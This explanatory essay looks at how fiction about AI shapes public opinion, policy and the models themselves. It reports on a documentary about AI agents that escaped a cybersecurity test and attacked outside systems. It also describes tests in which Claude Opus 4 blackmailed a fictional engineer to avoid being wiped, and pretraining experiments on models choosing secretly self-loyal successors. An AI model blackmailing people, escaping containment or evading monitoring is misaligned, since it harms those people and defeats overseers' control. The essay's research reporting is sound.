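Netflix made a documentary film about the attack. *AI Gone Wild* is a 27-minute episode of *Instadocs*, a series of quickly made documentaries on current topics. Those interviewed include Kokotajlo, Hugging Face head Clément Delangue, and Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), it was released on 12 October 2026 and uses AI-generated voices for the agents' conversations, with a different voice for each style of communication.

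In Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence unikla z izolace, nabourala se do cizích systémů*, Steve Yaccino, who made the film, defends the film's voices. His team wanted to show that the agents didn't all think alike. They had different tasks and strengths, disagreed with one another, and used emotional words, exclamation marks, expressions of amazement and a lot of colloquial language. Yaccino thought this looked like a deliberate choice by the AI, and wanted viewers to hear it.

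Delangue thought the film had humanised AI agents. The Turkish report *Hugging Face CEO'su, Netflix'i yapay zeka belgeselinde felaket gibi göstermekle suçladı* (2026) describes a post in which he said he was disappointed. He said he had spent more than two hours with the filmmakers trying to correct their mistakes, and had explained that AI agents are technological systems, not aliens. He thought they had chosen to frighten people to attract a larger audience, and had made an entertaining science fiction film. Netflix hadn't responded when the report appeared.

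Both men have a point about the voices. If the agents wrote in exclamation marks, a film that left them out would be less accurate. But an agent might use exclamation marks because people write that way, so someone reading the text can leave open whether the agent feels anything. A voice that sounds amazed settles that question for the viewer. Like Yudkowsky's novelist, who can't give the hero a sword with 30% probability, the filmmakers had to choose something definite. They could have shown the messages as text or used one flat voice for all the agents, though a flat voice would also suggest something, perhaps a cold machine like Skynet.

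The voices don't necessarily mislead viewers about everything. Playtech's favourable Romanian review, *REVIEW „AI Gone Wild”, documentarul de pe Netflix*, concludes from the film that the agents used methods nobody had foreseen to pursue the goals they were given, without becoming conscious or deciding to conquer the world. Piper and Eden wanted the public to understand this difference, and the reviewer credits the film with making it clear to people who know little about computers.

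Delangue's objection is closer to Zador and LeCun's than to Piper's. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", and notes that this is a personal opinion rather than a measurement. He would therefore probably find any frightening film about AI exaggerated. He may still be right about this one, since he has inside knowledge of the attack.

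Piper worried that science fiction makes the danger look ridiculous, but other critics had already objected that humanlike descriptions of the agents benefit AI companies. When the news broke in July, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that these companies gain from a "science fiction" mood. A company whose model has "gone rogue" appears to have built something powerful, and seems less to blame than one that has botched an experiment. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering precautions could have prevented the attack, and that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility.

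Platformer answers that OpenAI can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. The company left the models unattended for days, and they went to great lengths to achieve their training objectives. Someone who releases a dangerous dog is to blame for what it does, even though the dog chose whom to bite.

Delangue's more serious complaint may be about what the film left out. Asharq Al-Awsat lists the failures to contain and monitor the agents, and the trouble his staff had when they tried to use a closed commercial model against the attack before turning to an open one. He also wanted the film to stress that companies should answer for what their agents do. The point about open models suits his business, since Hugging Face distributes them, but the containment failures matter to anyone who wants to prevent another attack. Viewers can discount voices they find too human, but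 if they never hear about the missing safeguards, they may conclude that the agents were too clever to contain.

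## What the stories do to audiences, governments and AI systems

Both sides in the dispute over the *Terminator* comparison make claims about how stories affect audiences, and political scientists have begun to test such claims. AI companies also worry about how stories affect their systems, which they train on enormous amounts of human writing, including stories about machines that turn on people.

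### Do films make people fear "killer robots"?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on whether science fiction has this effect. As they explain on the political science website Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that killer robots would be fresh in their minds. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the term "killer robots" changed people's attitudes.

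Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found much the same in an earlier survey, where support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether the question used the phrase. She concluded that people fear such weapons because the weapons are frightening, although the phrase seems to affect how the media cover the campaign.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, so the films may have changed their minds, or people who already distrusted military technology may have enjoyed films that matched their views. Among the keenest fans, opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first. The question order was random, so this is evidence that being reminded of films increased their opposition, but not that watching films did. The result is also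 more likely to be a fluke because it appeared in one small group and not in the whole sample.

The finding that most people were unaffected is also limited, because an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, two groups can differ by about six percentage points by chance. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who dislike the weapons have other reasons, and the written answers support this conclusion, since few people mentioned science fiction.

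Surveys without an experiment provide even weaker evidence about causes. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a nationally representative American survey to look for links between watching science fiction and attitudes to AI. Such a survey can show whether fans think differently from other people, but not whether the films caused the difference.

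### Dystopian fiction and the case for rebellion

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) describes three experiments testing whether dystopian fiction makes people more willing to justify rebellion. The 971 participants were mostly young, and those in the second and third experiments were largely students. Some read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenage girl becomes the symbol of a revolt against a cruel government. Others were given *Divergent*, a similar series; clips from the *Fast & Furious* action films; or a factual account of protests in Thailand. A control group answered the questions before seeing anything.

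Everyone then rated how justified various actions are if people think a government is unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table compares the *Hunger Games* group with the control group across all three experiments, for the 550 people who rated every action. The differences come from unrounded averages.

| Action | *The Hunger Games* | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 | −1 |
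| Damaging property | 34 | 28 | +6 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 | +7 |

The story did not change opinion on peaceful lawbreaking, which most people already accepted. It raised acceptance of violence by a few points, though the average participant still thought violence was seldom justified. *Divergent* had a similar effect on opinion about violent protest and armed rebellion. In the third experiment, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest seven points more justifiable than people who had learned about the real protests in Thailand, so the fiction seems to have had an effect that news of a real conflict did not. Jones and Paris found no sign that dystopian stories reduce trust in politicians or make people feel powerless.

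The same data show why correlations can mislead. Participants who already knew *The Hunger Games* were about eight points more accepting of violence than those who didn't, slightly more than the effect of the clips. But they had chosen to read or watch it, and may have differed in other ways. When Jones and Paris took age and sex into account, the gap shrank to six points. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the remaining gap the story caused.

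The effect is probably real, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The statistical tests counted only increases as evidence, which made it easier for an increase to reach significance. The ratings also record what people were willing to say about an imaginary government soon after an exciting story. A seven-point shift on a scale is very different from an act such as the petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's home.

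The rulers in *The Hunger Games* are human, and the experiments included no questions about machines. If stories such as *The Terminator* affect audiences in the same way, they may change people's views about what a resistance is entitled to do more than their expectations of needing one. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator*, read *AI 2027* or do neither, then asking them how likely they think an AI takeover is, both immediately and a month later.

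### Two presidents and two films

A film that leaves most viewers unmoved could still matter if one of them is a president. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave theorize that people turn a story into a "synthetic experience", which mixes with what they know about the world and can crowd it out. They reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction and keep the facts. Their theory resembles Yudkowsky's complaint that people remember the *Terminator* films as if they were history. Jones and Paris's article on Good Authority says Daniel and Musgrave found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers shaped important parts of American foreign policy under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush.

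The best-known example involving a computer is *WarGames* (1983). A teenager dials into what he thinks is a games company and starts playing "Global Thermonuclear War", but he has reached a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and doesn't distinguish the game from reality. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched the film at Camp David on its opening weekend. A few days later, at a meeting about other matters, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and some members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey came back a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

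In September 1984, fifteen months after *WarGames* came out, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications. There is good evidence that the film prompted his question, since he asked it in front of many people and referred to the plot, but weaker evidence that it caused the directive. Officials had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, had warned about it in a 1967 paper, and the film's screenwriters consulted him. Without the film, the government might have acted anyway, perhaps later. But Ware's warning had been available for sixteen years without leading to such a directive, so the film probably helped by bringing the problem to the attention of someone who could order an investigation.

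Reagan took a question from the film and had someone find out the answer, rather than treating the film as evidence. Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't apply to that use of fiction. But the question was about intruders, and the directive dealt with hackers and spies. It didn't cover the film's other danger, that a government might let a computer launch its missiles.

The evidence for the second case is much weaker. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI called the Entity escapes human control, sinks a submarine and manipulates what people see and hear. Joe Biden watched it at Camp David one weekend. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if he hadn't already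 been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

Reed did not rule out that Biden was already worried, and other events suggest that he was. The White House had said in July, within days of the film's release, that it was preparing an order. Reed also mentioned that Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned how AI can imitate a voice. The film may have strengthened his resolve, but nobody has pointed to a part of the order that would have been different without it. Journalists also have a reason to repeat the anecdote whether or not the film mattered, because it makes a dull document more interesting.

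### Why AI companies worry about stories

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, called *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, most of it from the internet. In the second, developers train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. If much of the writing about AI describes machines that deceive and kill people, a model continuing a text about an AI may predict that the AI will do the same. When the text is a set of instructions to the model itself, the model behaves the way it predicts the AI would.

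Anthropic believes that portrayals of evil AI led its model Claude Opus 4 to resort to blackmail in tests. In May 2026, Euronews (2026) quoted a company statement that "the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil". In one test, the model manages a fictional company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that Kyle, a fictional man, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in such tests up to 96% of the time, and models from other developers sometimes did the same.

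In the company's more cautious technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that it had mostly just failed to prevent it. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no email account or other tools. They suggest that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated its instructions as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

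They have some evidence for this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly playing a character. They also trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well. Many of these describe ordinary difficult conversations and none is specifically about blackmail, but they narrate how the AI thinks through its decisions. Training on a large set of these stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

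None of this proves that hostile fiction caused the bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues added stories about kind AIs, but did not report what happens when a model never sees the hostile ones. The added stories could improve a model's behaviour wherever the bad behaviour came from. A model could also have learned from crime novels, or from news about people, that blackmail is a sensible move for a character who wants to survive and has a secret to use. Kutasov and colleagues admit they don't know which features of the stories matter.

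Futurism criticised Anthropic for blaming a fault in its own product on what humans have written about AI. The criticism is fair to the extent that Anthropic chose the text and designed the later training. Anthropic's technical account does attribute much of the fault to gaps in that training. The Next Web (2026) argued that it hardly matters to Kyle whether the model wanted to survive or was imitating a character who did, because he receives the same letter either way.

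### Training models on different stories about AI

A direct test requires training several models from the beginning on different text, which is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with fairly small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text with discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000 removed, about 9% of the total. Others learned from ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents in which AIs in risky situations behave either badly or well. Other language models wrote these documents, nearly 15 million in all, in forms ranging from research papers to film plots.

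They then gave each model thousands of short dilemmas, each with two possible answers. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor, the model had to choose between making its own successor loyal to the developers and secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table shows the share of bad choices on the dilemmas that matched the extra documents, before and after the second stage of training.

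| Text used in pretraining | Before later training | After, when addressed as an AI assistant | After, when also told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| The same, added only at the end | 74% | 48% | 43% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 12% | 9% |

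Training text about AI clearly affects how a model answers. Removing discussion of AI from that text lowered the share of bad choices by 14 percentage points, but after later training the reduction was only 4 to 10 points, depending on the instructions given with the question. Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, with an advantage of about 36 points at first and 22 to 29 points after later training. These documents also improved answers to questions that had no matching documents.

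When Tice and colleagues spread documents about badly behaved AI through the whole of pretraining, the model made slightly more bad choices at first, but after later training it made fewer than a model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that developers may find it easier to train a model out of behaviour it has learned to recognise. Documents added only at the end of pretraining had a much larger effect, and later training didn't remove all of it. More hostile text therefore doesn't always produce a more hostile model, and the timing seems to matter a good deal.

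A model that answered two-choice questions at random would choose badly half the time. The model trained on ordinary text did so 45% of the time, slightly better than chance, though a small model may have misunderstood some of the questions. Guessing can't explain the 74%. But choosing an answer is far easier than planning blackmail, and these models were too weak for tests like the one with Kyle. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance. Their later training was simpler than what large companies use, and its safety examples dealt mainly with users who ask for dangerous or offensive things.

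The experiment didn't isolate the effect of fiction, which for novelists is the largest gap in the evidence. The filter also removed news, research, warnings by people such as Yudkowsky, and neutral writing about AI. The effect of removing only fiction, such as *The Terminator* and *R.U.R.*, is unknown.

### Removing stories or adding better ones

One remedy is to remove stories about hostile machines from the training text. This would fit the theory, but the gain after later training was small in this experiment, and a model that had never read about an AI deceiving anyone might be worse at recognising deception. Tice and colleagues point out that their documents about well-behaved AI often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, and a model can learn from these only if it has some idea of what the harmful option is.

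Adding text about well-behaved AI works better and doesn't require anyone to stop writing, though it lowered the small models' average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning by 2 to 4 percentage points. It is less clear whether the added text should be fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried stories, including public-domain classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a cheerful AI companion, but these worked much less well than short documents about what an AI should do in a crisis. They suspect that too much of each story was scenery and plot, or that their models were too small to apply a lesson from such a story to a dilemma about being shut down. Anthropic's stories, which explain an AI's reasons at length, did help its larger models.

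Neither remedy deals with every cause of misalignment, and neither would have helped with the tomato-watching agent, which was not trained on novels. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but that its checks can't rule out other harmful behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes further failures in leading models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

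These results give writers little reason to stop telling stories about AI takeover, or to keep them off the internet. The extra documents about badly behaved AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or fragments of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is as much text as 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. Spread through pretraining, they raised the share of bad choices by 6 points, and later training more than reversed the increase. One more novel would make no measurable difference. The documents added near the end of training did more harm, with as much text as fewer than 4,000 novels, but developers choose the text used at that stage and can leave such documents out.

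Withholding these stories would deprive people of warnings. Yudkowsky's aliens, the committee in *AI 2027* and Butler's professor all help readers think about a danger before it arrives. A cautious writer would also have to withhold research papers that experts use to find mistakes in one another's plans. If the warnings are right, losing them would be much worse than having a slightly less well-behaved model. People also need to read them to find out why any are wrong.

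The case for excluding text from training is strongest for technical writing. Tice and colleagues worry that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it isn't being monitored. A developer could remove those descriptions from the training data, while keeping them available to human researchers, without removing any stories about robots.
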